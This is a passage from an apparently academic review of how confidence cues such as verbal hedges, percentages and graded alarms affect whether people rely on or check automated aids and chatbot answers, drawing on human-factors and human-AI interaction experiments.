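Consider 100 of these missions. The aid is "highly" confident on 50 and right on 45 of them. It is "somewhat" confident on the other 50 and right on 30. A student who accepts every recommendation makes 75 correct decisions. If she becomes wary of "somewhat" and rejects 10 of those 50 at random, she will on average reject 6 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, which lowers her average total to 73.

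All 50 recommendations carry the same label, so the label can't help her find the 20 wrong ones. In signal detection theory, the label changes her criterion but not her sensitivity, which depends on what she can see in the mission itself.

Even a student who used the labels perfectly would have gained little. The table shows the share of decisions such a student would get right by always setting the best possible criterion, assuming the evidence is normally distributed.

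| Student's own $d'$ | Without the labels | With the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 88.8% |

A student with no judgment of her own should accept every recommendation, because even those labeled "somewhat" are right more often than not, while a student with very good judgment hardly needs the labels. For students in between, the labels add less than 3 points, and an experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily fail to detect so small a gain. The result is therefore weaker evidence against confidence cues than it appears.

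McGuirl and Sarter's icing aid was right 89% of the time at high confidence but only 25% at low confidence, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out. Some pilots reported that they always rejected its low-confidence advice, which would have been right 75% of the time. By contrast, a student who rejected every "somewhat" recommendation would have been right only 40% of the time.

The tenant's position is probably closer to the students'. If answers marked "I'm fairly sure, but check this" are right 60% of the time, one month is still her best guess for the notice period. The hedge helps her only if she looks up the clause in her contract.

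A hedge can prompt people to check a recommendation without helping them judge it better. On half of the missions, the students' screen also showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation, and this helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It did not help significantly more when the aid was "somewhat" confident, although the students had the most reason to study the calculation then.

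### How differently people read the same phrase

Chatbots seldom define the phrases they use to express confidence, so users interpret them in their own way. Psychologists who study *verbal probability*, the expression of likelihood in words, have found that these interpretations vary a lot. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing large individual differences in how people interpret even "very confident".

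Climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In a 2014 paper, Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries understood such statements. People read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

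This kind of reading can remove the benefit of a perfectly calibrated cue. Suppose Assistant B writes "very likely" where it used to write "95%", and the user takes that to mean about 70%. Because 70% is below her 75% threshold, she checks all 100 answers. Assistant B's estimates are correct, but she loses as much time as she would with the underconfident assistant.

The study by Rathi and colleagues gives some idea of how much readers disagree about a language model's own phrases. The researchers had three people in each language rate the strength of GPT-4o's phrases. They measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin.

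Ordinary readers probably agree less than that, because Rathi and colleagues screened a larger group and kept only raters whose judgments were close to their own. The raters mostly agreed on which phrases were weak but disagreed more often about whether a phrase was moderate or strong. Confusing the two can do harm, because a reader who takes "fairly sure" to mean near certainty has no reason to check.

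### The same hedge in another language

Rathi and colleagues also tested whether one person reads a hedge differently in two languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

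Participants relied on the AI more often in Japanese than in English when the opening contained a phrase about certainty of any strength. For weak and moderate phrases, reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English. For strong phrases, participants relied on the AI 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

The same people answered in both languages, so differences in character between groups of speakers can't explain the gap between Japanese and English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that participants adjusted to how often speakers of each language hedge. Japanese speakers hedge a lot, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt.

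Suppose two speakers are each right 80% of the time. The first hedges on 10% of her right answers and 50% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she hedges on 8 right and 10 wrong, so a hedged answer has a 44% chance of being right. The second hedges out of politeness on 50% of her right answers and 70% of her wrong ones. She hedges on 40 right and 14 wrong, so her hedged answers have a 74% chance of being right, and a listener should give her hedges less weight.

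Users are therefore wrong to discount a hedge only if the model hedges more selectively than people do in that language. GPT-4o mostly didn't, since its accuracy varied only slightly with its wording. If a developer trained a model to hedge only on doubtful answers, users reading it in Japanese might still discount the hedges, even if they were translated correctly.

Rathi and colleagues summarize the danger by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The result is 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. These figures leave out the weakly worded answers, which made up most of GPT-4o's Japanese output, so they don't show which users face the greater risk overall. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of wording, because participants never saw an actual answer and had little besides the wording to judge by.

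Removing the phrases wouldn't make readers more cautious. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so a simple "It's one month" can be the most convincing wording.

### What a number gains and loses

A number avoids some of these difficulties because the user can compare it directly with her threshold for checking, and translation doesn't change it. However, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people, including experts, often misinterpreted numerical uncertainty, and many preferred words because they found them more intuitive.

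Users can also interpret the same percentage in different ways. Warren and colleagues showed designs for chatbot confidence displays to eight people and asked what the figures meant. Some read the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

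These readings call for different actions. Suppose the tenant's assistant makes 20 statements about her notice and adds "85% confident". If 85% is the probability that every statement is right, the answer will probably need no correction. If 85% is the share of statements that are right, three of the 20 are wrong and she has to find them. If she thinks the assistant has already checked everything, she won't look for errors.

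Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no reliability indicator, and some had only source icons. The others showed high or low confidence in one of four forms: a small label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, or confident or doubtful wording alongside source icons.

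Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers with high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers with low confidence 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and it did not vary significantly between the four forms. Someone who took "30%" at face value would think the answer was probably wrong and rate it below 3. Most people seem not to have taken the low-confidence signals that literally.

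The participants only looked at a screenshot, and nothing depended on their judgment, so they may have paid the indicator little attention. Right answers scored only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, which suggests the participants couldn't or didn't assess the content closely either.

People's stated preferences for confidence cues may not predict how those cues affect them. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. It was significantly lower than with labels, though the difference was again small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, but asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they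 checked its answers.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues measured how people respond to hedged answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source they liked, including their own web searches. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

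In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and the other impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
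|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of the hedge matters. Their evidence for this is weaker than these results suggest, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. However, the group that saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system again less than the group that saw impersonal ones.

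Even randomly placed hedges helped, since almost anything that made participants depend less on this AI was likely to help. It was wrong half of the time, and people without it did better than people who had it. In the first-person group, accuracy was 76% on hedged answers and 74% on unhedged ones, so the hedges seem to have worked as a general warning about the system.

The impersonal hedges look more like a cue about the particular answer. People who saw them agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. The group that saw no hedges agreed with 81%, so people who saw hedges on some answers may have been reassured when a hedge was missing, much as people are when an alarm stays silent. The first-person group agreed with 73% of hedged answers and 80% of unhedged ones, but the difference was not significant.

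The same pattern appears when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. People who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere answered 44% of these questions correctly, compared with 33% in both the impersonal and no-hedge groups. People seem to have doubted the AI when it said "I'm not sure" and the claim when it said "It's not clear." When participants explained the hedges in their own words, 21% of the first-person group attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. Kim and colleagues didn't set out to test this contrast, so it needs its own study.

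Randomly placed hedges would probably do harm with a better assistant. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each hedge would lower their chance of answering correctly by about 9 percentage points:

$$0.9 \times (-11.7) + 0.1 \times 15.2 \approx -9$$

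The break-even point is an accuracy of about 57%. Above that, the hedges help only if the assistant uses them more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

Readers also gave the hedges less weight than the words might suggest. They still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that opened with an admission of doubt and accepted about half of the hedged answers that were wrong.

### One score for the answer or one for each word

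A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, which a single hedge or percentage can't show. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail in expressing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could click links in the answers or search the web.

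One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with a single figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, with darker red for more uncertainty.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
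|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

The shaded words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so, as with the vehicles, the cue changed how much people relied on the system without helping them find its errors. None of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly.

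The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram felt like a check in itself, and one participant skipped verification because the tool had already summarized the key information. The diagram also added text, and extra explanation alone can make an answer more believable. The percentages came from the same model that might have made the mistake, so reading them could not replace checking a second source.

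The single number for the whole answer did not significantly change whether people agreed with the answer or checked it against outside sources. Both the number and the diagram made people less confident in their own final answers.

The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. The bar, the diagram and the shading also look different, and their numbers came from different methods. The model stated its confidence for the whole answer and for each argument, while the shading reflected token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. The experiment fairly compares three products, but it can't show which feature of a product had the effect.

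Token probabilities could mislead readers because they show how predictable each word was. A harmless choice between two synonyms can turn a word red, while a false statement in familiar wording stays unshaded. Since most words in fluent text are fairly predictable, readers may see a mostly unshaded answer and take the lack of colour as a sign that it is correct. This would explain the higher agreement, but the experiment didn't test it. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, and others called it visual noise.

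### Why the results disagree

Research on automation has also produced conflicting results about whether the form of a cue matters. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments in which Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these forms improved people's use of the aid. By contrast, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found in 2011 that the design of a reliability display affected how people relied on an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat.

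The two findings may be compatible. Odds of 39 to 1 and a probability of 97.5% are equivalent, so someone who understands both should act on them in the same way. Neyedli and colleagues compared graphical displays, which can also differ in how easily people notice the reliability information and connect it to the target. Confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varied notation and layout separately.

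Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what users can do when they doubt the machine. The icing pilots could reject low-confidence advice, because it was usually wrong. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and people who did so without the AI got 74% of the questions right. The students choosing vehicles had to find the errors themselves, and the advice they received was usually right even when the aid was less confident. A phrase could therefore convey the same probability in all three cases but improve decisions only in the first two.

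The position of the cue may also matter. Kim and colleagues replaced the "Yes" or "No" with the hedge, where readers could hardly miss it. Villavicencio and colleagues showed a separate bar, which had no significant effect on agreement, although the questions were similar. But Kim and colleagues made half of the answers express doubt, while the bar showed a model's own confidence estimates, which are often too high. Either difference could explain the results.

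Graded alarms have helped people in some experiments where they had a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people depend more on the cue when they have less time to verify advice, but the students in their own study had only one task.

None of this shows how much of the trouble with chatbots comes from misreading. Kim and colleagues and Rathi and colleagues recorded whether people relied on a hedged answer, but not how likely they thought it was to be right. Someone who agrees with an answer that begins "I'm not sure" may think it is 70% likely to be right, or may think it is 40% likely and not want to spend time checking. Clearer wording would help only if she has misread the hedge.

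## Whether busy users notice and use the cue

Premise 5 of the argument for transfer is that users notice the cue and have time to act on it. A user may understand a hedge exactly as the developer meant it and still not have time to act on it. In some experiments with alarms, people benefited most from a graded cue when they were busiest, although a common worry is that busy people ignore such cues.

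"Ignoring a cue" can mean not seeing it, seeing it without having time to act, or acting on it at the expense of another task. A brighter display could help an operator who hasn't seen the cue, but it wouldn't give her more time and could draw her away from her other work.

Ignoring a cue can also be the right decision. Checking Assistant B's 40 doubtful answers, 17 of which were wrong, took 40 minutes and prevented errors that would have wasted 68. Suppose the user is now so busy that a minute is worth as much to her as two minutes in a quiet hour, while each uncaught error will still waste 4 quiet minutes later. Checking would then take the equivalent of 80 quiet minutes to save 68, so she should accept all 40 answers without checking them.

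A user who stops checking as soon as she gets busy may appear to have stopped reading the confidence figures. To find out whether users see a cue, an experimenter has to compare how they respond to its different levels. The experimenter also has to measure how well they do their other work, to find out whether the cue interferes with it.

### A two-level alarm under load

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, gave 30 students several tasks at once. Each student did a tracking task and managed a set of pumps on one screen, while an alarm system on a second screen, at a right angle to the first, monitored two engines. When an alarm went off, the student could ignore it or press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure before deciding whether anything needed fixing. In the first and last quarters of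 each half-hour session, students tracked by hand and pumps broke down at random. In between, an autopilot did the tracking and the pumps worked.

Every student used two alarm systems. Each system raised 100 alarms per session, and 18 of them were true. The ordinary system always gave the same signal. The likelihood alarm gave a red "DANGER" signal with a high tone 16 times, and 14 of these were true. The other 84 times it gave a yellow "WARNING" signal with a lower tone, and 4 of these were true. The students knew these likelihoods in advance.

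| Alarms that students investigated | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |

Students investigated fewer alarms when they were busy, but the likelihood alarm's advantage on true alarms was larger then. They must have noticed the difference between the two signals. True and false alarms of the same level looked and sounded alike, so the rates in the table imply that students investigated about 96% of the "DANGER" alarms and 25% of the "WARNING" ones.

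They were right to ignore most of the warnings. Under the scoring rules, a student who investigated a real problem and fixed it earned 3 points, and one who ignored it lost 3. Investigating a false alarm earned nothing overall, while ignoring it earned 1 point. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is true, investigating pays when

$$3p > -3p + (1 - p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

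The ordinary alarm, at 18%, was only just worth investigating every time, and the "WARNING" signal, at 5%, was never worth investigating. Students who responded at the rates in the table and always judged the engine readings correctly would have earned about 44 points per session with the ordinary alarm, where the best possible average was 54, and about 92 with the likelihood alarm, where it was 110.

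Bustamante and Bliss don't report how well the students did at tracking or at managing the pumps, so their results can't show whether the likelihood alarm hurt performance on those tasks. Harm seems unlikely, because the alarm led students to interrupt those tasks less often.

The 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave a similar result. According to Wickens and Colcombe, likelihood alarms helped people with the monitoring task when the tracking task was hard, and did not affect the tracking itself. The experiment had only four participants, but the result makes sense because a busy person gains more from knowing which alarms she can safely ignore.

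### When people can check an alarm first

In a later experiment, 60 people played control-room operators in a simulated chemical plant. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, while an automated monitor checked every 8 seconds whether a container of the finished product was faulty. Half had an ordinary alarm, and the other half had a likelihood alarm that split the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings. Out of 100 containers, 16 set off a red alarm and 52 set off an amber warning. Of the 16 that set off a red alarm, 14 were faulty. Half of the people in each group could also open a picture of the container and count its marks, which showed for certain whether it was faulty.

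| Response to an alert | Ordinary alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when no picture was available | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired it without looking, when a picture was available | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Looked at the picture first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the likelihood alarm completed more orders correctly than those with the ordinary alarm, whether or not they could check the containers. They also made fewer wrong decisions about repairs when they couldn't check, though both groups made equally few when they could. The likelihood alarm therefore improved the other task without making the monitoring worse.

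The researchers also report that checking slowed the ordering only for people with the ordinary alarm. Their data don't support this, because the effect of checking did not differ significantly between the two alarms.

The option to check the picture explains why people treated the red alarm so differently. A wrong decision lost 2 points and a correct order earned 1.5. Repairing immediately after a red alarm was a mistake 2 times in 16, an average loss of 0.25 points, or a sixth of what an order earned. Checking was therefore worthwhile only if it took less than a sixth of the time an order took. Most people didn't check after red alarms, and some of those who did may have been too careful.

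Acting on the cue was easy in both experiments. Students could see the engine readings by pressing one key, and the plant's operators only had to count 15 or 16 marks. The plant experiment also kept the workload constant, so it shows that people with two tasks can use a graded cue, but not what happens as the workload increases.

### Alerts that slowed pilots down

Likelihood alerts did little to help the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments. Each experiment had 12 pilots and included easy and hard versions of the joystick task. In the first experiment, the automation missed conflicts about as often as it raised false alarms. In the second, it raised about four false alarms for every miss.

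In the first experiment, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with the likelihood alert than with the ordinary one. The increase was larger with a coloured border than with a voice. Pilots responded to conflicts faster with the likelihood alert when the joystick task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, when the joystick task was hard, the likelihood alert made pilots worse at telling conflicts from safe passes. The coloured version also slowed them down.

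The pilots almost certainly saw the coloured alert, because it lit up the whole edge of the traffic display. A better explanation is that the levels gave them little useful information. The table shows how often each signal was right, calculated from the number of events of each kind.

| Chance that the signal was right | Ordinary alarm | Strong level | Weaker level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante and Bliss | 18% | 88% | 5% |
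| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

Bustamante and Bliss split a poor alarm into one signal worth investigating and another that students could mostly ignore. Wickens and Colcombe's strong alert was hardly more reliable than their ordinary one, and their middle level, shown in amber, was right about half of the time. It marked aircraft that would pass 3 or 4 miles away, on either side of the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass, which were also the hardest cases to judge by eye. When the alert turned amber, a pilot busy with the joystick had to look across and work out for herself whether there was a conflict.

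Wickens and Colcombe also conclude that likelihood alerts don't reduce the harm from frequent false alarms. This conclusion is weak because it depends on a non-significant interaction between two small groups of pilots. There was also no overall harm to reduce, since pilots in the second experiment had more false alarms but about 11% lower tracking error, and they detected conflicts much more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that these pilots could ignore the traffic display while it was silent because the alerts missed fewer conflicts.

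### Cues that people have to keep watching

Many reliability displays work only if the user keeps looking at them, unlike an alarm, which interrupts. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested such a display in *Automation Transparency*, with 34 drivers in a simulator. Each driver searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. Fog, which makes a car's laser sensors less reliable, came and went. Some drivers had a display of the car's "heartbeat", which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

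Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely. At the most dangerous moment they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other drivers, and they swerved less sharply. They didn't respond significantly faster, so they probably did better because they already knew what was around them. In the thick fog before the takeover, the share of time they spent looking at the road was about 22 percentage points higher than in clear air, and the share they spent looking at the tablet was about 22 points lower. The other drivers could see the same fog through the windscreen but didn't significantly change where they looked.

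These drivers noticed the cue and acted on it, but they solved fewer of the search problems in their other task than the other drivers did. This was true even in clear air, when the display gave them no reason to worry. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They also reported making more effort, but the other workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. In interviews, they complained about having to watch the display all the time.

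Whether the display is worth this effort depends on how often the car fails. In the simulator it failed once in 20 minutes. If a real car failed once a year, its driver would have to watch the display on every trip to benefit once. Kunze and colleagues suspect that drivers wouldn't keep watching if the car seemed to be driving safely.

Remote robot operators seem to have had a similar problem. Yanco, summarizing the experiment by Desai and colleagues, reports that operators who received feedback divided control better but had a higher workload and switched control modes more often. Some of the extra switching was probably necessary, because operators have to change modes to give the robot control at the right times. The groups also differed in age, averaging 37 for the 12 people without feedback and 22 for the 16 who received it, which may account for some of the difference.

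The effect of status feedback on trust is less clear than Yanco's slides suggest. The slides list no difference, but status feedback can improve trust, according to a report on the same project in Grantome, a database of research grants. The report covers several experiments, so its finding may come from a different one.

Yanco recommends giving operators feedback only when the robot is failing. This would spare them from reading reports that the robot is working well. But operators would start to treat the absence of feedback as a sign that all is well, so the robot would have to detect nearly all of its own failures.

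### What a cue needs when its user is busy

The alerts that helped busy people paired each level with a different action. A student could investigate "DANGER" and ignore "WARNING", and a plant operator could repair a container after a red alarm and check it after an amber one. The pilots' amber alert didn't determine what they should do.

The number of levels seems to matter less. The heartbeat display had four rates in the experiment, and drivers still used it well, perhaps because they could look at the road a little more or a little less. Two levels are probably enough when the user has only two options.

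Sound helps when the user's eyes are busy. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes when a voice gave the alert than when a border changed colour ($d'$ of 2.14 against 1.37), and their tracking was just as good. In the second experiment, which had more alarms, the voice seemed to make their tracking slightly worse, but the effect was only marginally significant. This suggests that a cue people can't miss may disrupt them more when it is frequent.

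Making strong cues rare would also be reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The "DANGER" signal was both rare and usually right, and Bustamante and Bliss didn't vary its frequency and accuracy separately. A rare signal that was usually wrong would presumably not have helped.

### How a hedge compares with an alarm

A hedge has some advantages over a display in the corner of a screen. The user is already looking at the answer when the hedge appears, and the words stay on the screen while she deals with something else. If the answer opens with "I'm not sure", she will probably see it.

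A user has to read a hedge to learn anything from it. A student could recognize a red circle or a high tone without reading, whereas "I'm sure" and "I'm fairly sure" look almost the same. A tenant in a hurry may look for the notice period, find "one month" and skip the rest of the sentence. A hedge in the middle of an answer is easier to overlook when the answer is long.

A short hedge takes much less time to read than a good one can save. Assistant B's confidence figures saved the user 28 minutes over 100 answers, or about 17 seconds per answer. A phrase that takes two seconds to read would use up little of that time, but a diagram of the model's reasoning, like the one Villavicencio and colleagues tested, could easily use up all of it.

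Finding a way to check the answer is often the harder part. A tenant who reads "I'm fairly sure, but check this" still has to find the right clause in her contract. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real chatbot conversations, mostly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, including about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% of the chatbots' answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may have lost some links and the search for mentions of authority also picked up unrelated phrases. Even so, many users who wanted to check an answer would have had to find a source themselves.

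A link would make checking easier for the tenant, as the single key press did for the students. Acting on a hedge would then be worthwhile even when she is busy.

### Hedges on every answer

If a developer makes the model hedge more often to guard against errors, the hedges can become useless. For Assistant B's user, a hedged answer is worth checking if more than 25% of hedged answers are wrong. If the assistant hedges only on its 40 doubtful answers, 42.5% of them are wrong, so she should check them all. If it hedges on all 100 answers, only 20% are wrong, so she should ignore the hedges.

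Suppose the assistant hedges on its 40 doubtful answers and also on $x$ of the 60 better ones, of which 5% are wrong. Acting on the hedge stops being worthwhile when

$$\frac{17 + 0.05x}{40 + x} = 0.25, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = 35$$

The assistant can therefore hedge on up to 35 of its better answers before the user should stop checking hedged answers, although each extra hedge makes her check another answer that is probably right. If she is busy and checking takes more away from her other work, she should stop when fewer of those answers are hedged.

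This can happen even if she isn't tired of the hedges. The same arithmetic explains part of the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to an alarm that is often false. People may also stop reading a phrase they have seen hundreds of times, even if it is informative. The alarm experiments make this plausible for text. But an alarm sounds the same whether it is true or false, while a model can vary the wording of a hedge or say what it is unsure about.

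Hedges are already common in some chatbots' answers. Biswas and Lin searched for set phrases that express uncertainty or limits, and found them in 62% of Grok's answers. Some of these phrases may concern minor details, but when most answers contain a hedge, a user learns little from each one. An agent's requests for permission could also become less informative if it makes too many.

### What chatbot users do about hedges

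A hedge can prompt people to check when checking is easy. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park asked six people to answer obscure quiz questions with help from ChatGPT. Each answer came with a "View Source" button, and half included the words "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with the hedge and 30% of those without it.

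That is a large difference, but six people are too few to estimate it well. Sohn and colleagues don't report significance tests or whether the extra checks helped participants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Half of the sources were unrelated to the answer, and participants adopted only 16% of answers after opening the source and finding it unrelated.

The adoption figures don't fit together. Participants adopted 66 of the 120 answers that had unrelated sources. If they adopted only 16% of the 64 whose sources they opened, they must have adopted almost all of the other 56. By the same calculation, they adopted about 62% of the answers whose matching sources they didn't open. Participants shouldn't have been able to tell matching sources from unrelated ones without opening them, so at least one of these figures may be wrong, or the percentages may be averaged across participants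 rather than answers.

Sohn and colleagues gave participants no other task, and neither did Kim and colleagues or Villavicencio and colleagues in their experiments with hedged medical answers. The alarm research suggests a direct test, in which participants do a joystick tracking task while an assistant answers their questions and hedges some of the answers. The researchers would vary the difficulty of the tracking task and record which answers participants check and how well they track. If participants still treated hedged and unhedged answers differently when the tracking task was hard, they would have noticed the hedges, even if they checked fewer answers overall.

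Real conversations include busy users, but their records don't show how busy anyone was. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify users' replies. A reply counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as challenging if it disputed the answer. Relative to carrying on, checking was 1.10 times as likely after an answer with uncertainty wording as after one without it, and challenging was 1.04 times as likely. If 10 users checked an answer without such wording for every 100 who carried on, about 11 would check an answer with it for every 100 who carried on.

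People may check more than this small difference suggests. Biswas and Lin counted only exchanges in which the user wrote back, and their records don't include clicks on links or searches elsewhere. A tenant who read the hedge, found the clause in her contract and never returned to the chat would not be in the data. The difference also may not come from the wording, since chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would have asked more about anyway.

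The association was stronger for answers that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation. Users were 1.23 times as likely to check these answers and 1.24 times as likely to challenge them. This fits the idea that people need a clear action as well as an expression of doubt, but Biswas and Lin didn't directly compare the two kinds of wording, and the answers containing each may have differed in other ways. The association also varied by subject. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were more likely to check an answer with uncertainty wording but less likely to challenge it.

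Making people read a warning doesn't guarantee they will know how to act on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people chatbot conversations about health. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first viewed a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card stayed on the screen for at least 5 seconds, and participants had to rate its importance, so they could hardly overlook it.

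The cards lowered average trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. People's confidence about deciding when to use one did not differ significantly (an average of 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them). When participants wrote down their thoughts, many said they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad result, since some participants may have been too sure of their judgment before. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether participants made good decisions or whether the effect lasted beyond a single session. The cards also described language models in general, while a hedge on a single answer can be more specific. For example, "Check the notice clause in your contract, because some contracts require two months" gives the tenant a specific check that may take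 only a minute.

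## What differs when the cue comes from a conversation partner

A hedge that names the clause to check gives the tenant more information than an amber border would. She can also reply to it. She might ask which contracts require two months, mention that she rents month to month, or just write "Are you sure?"

Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that a person using a language-model assistant has the same choice as the operator of a robot or an alarm: accept the output, check it, or take over. Conversation could undermine this premise because people respond to a speaker's manner as well as to the words, and the user's reply can change the assistant's answer. One answer can also contain dozens of claims, and the assistant may have misunderstood the question.

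### The same words from a different speaker

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a trivia game to test whether people rely on the same phrase equally in different settings. As in the bilingual experiment by Rathi and colleagues, players saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and got no points for choosing to look the answer up. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

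In the first experiment, two agents used the same phrases, but one began half of its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues emphasize a difference of about 30% in reliance between participants who held different views of the friendly agent's competence. This difference is a correlation, and participants rated the agents after playing, so some may have called an agent competent because they had relied on it.

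The second experiment varied the other phrases that an agent used. A confident agent mixed moderate phrases with strong ones such as "I'm certain it's", and an unconfident agent mixed the same moderate phrases with weak ones such as "It could be". Participants thought the unconfident agent less competent, yet they relied on its moderate phrases more often, 57% of the time against 52%. (Zhou and colleagues also give these figures as 54% and 49%, with the same gap.)

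It is sensible to interpret a speaker's phrase by comparing it with the other phrases that speaker uses. The confident agent never says anything weaker than "I'm pretty sure," so it probably uses that phrase for its doubtful answers. The unconfident agent uses the same phrase for its best answers. An operator would interpret the middle level of a graded alarm in the same way.

Participants also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (59% of the time) than for law (50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people think of AI as a machine that is good at calculation, though that was less true of the language models of 2024 than of calculators.

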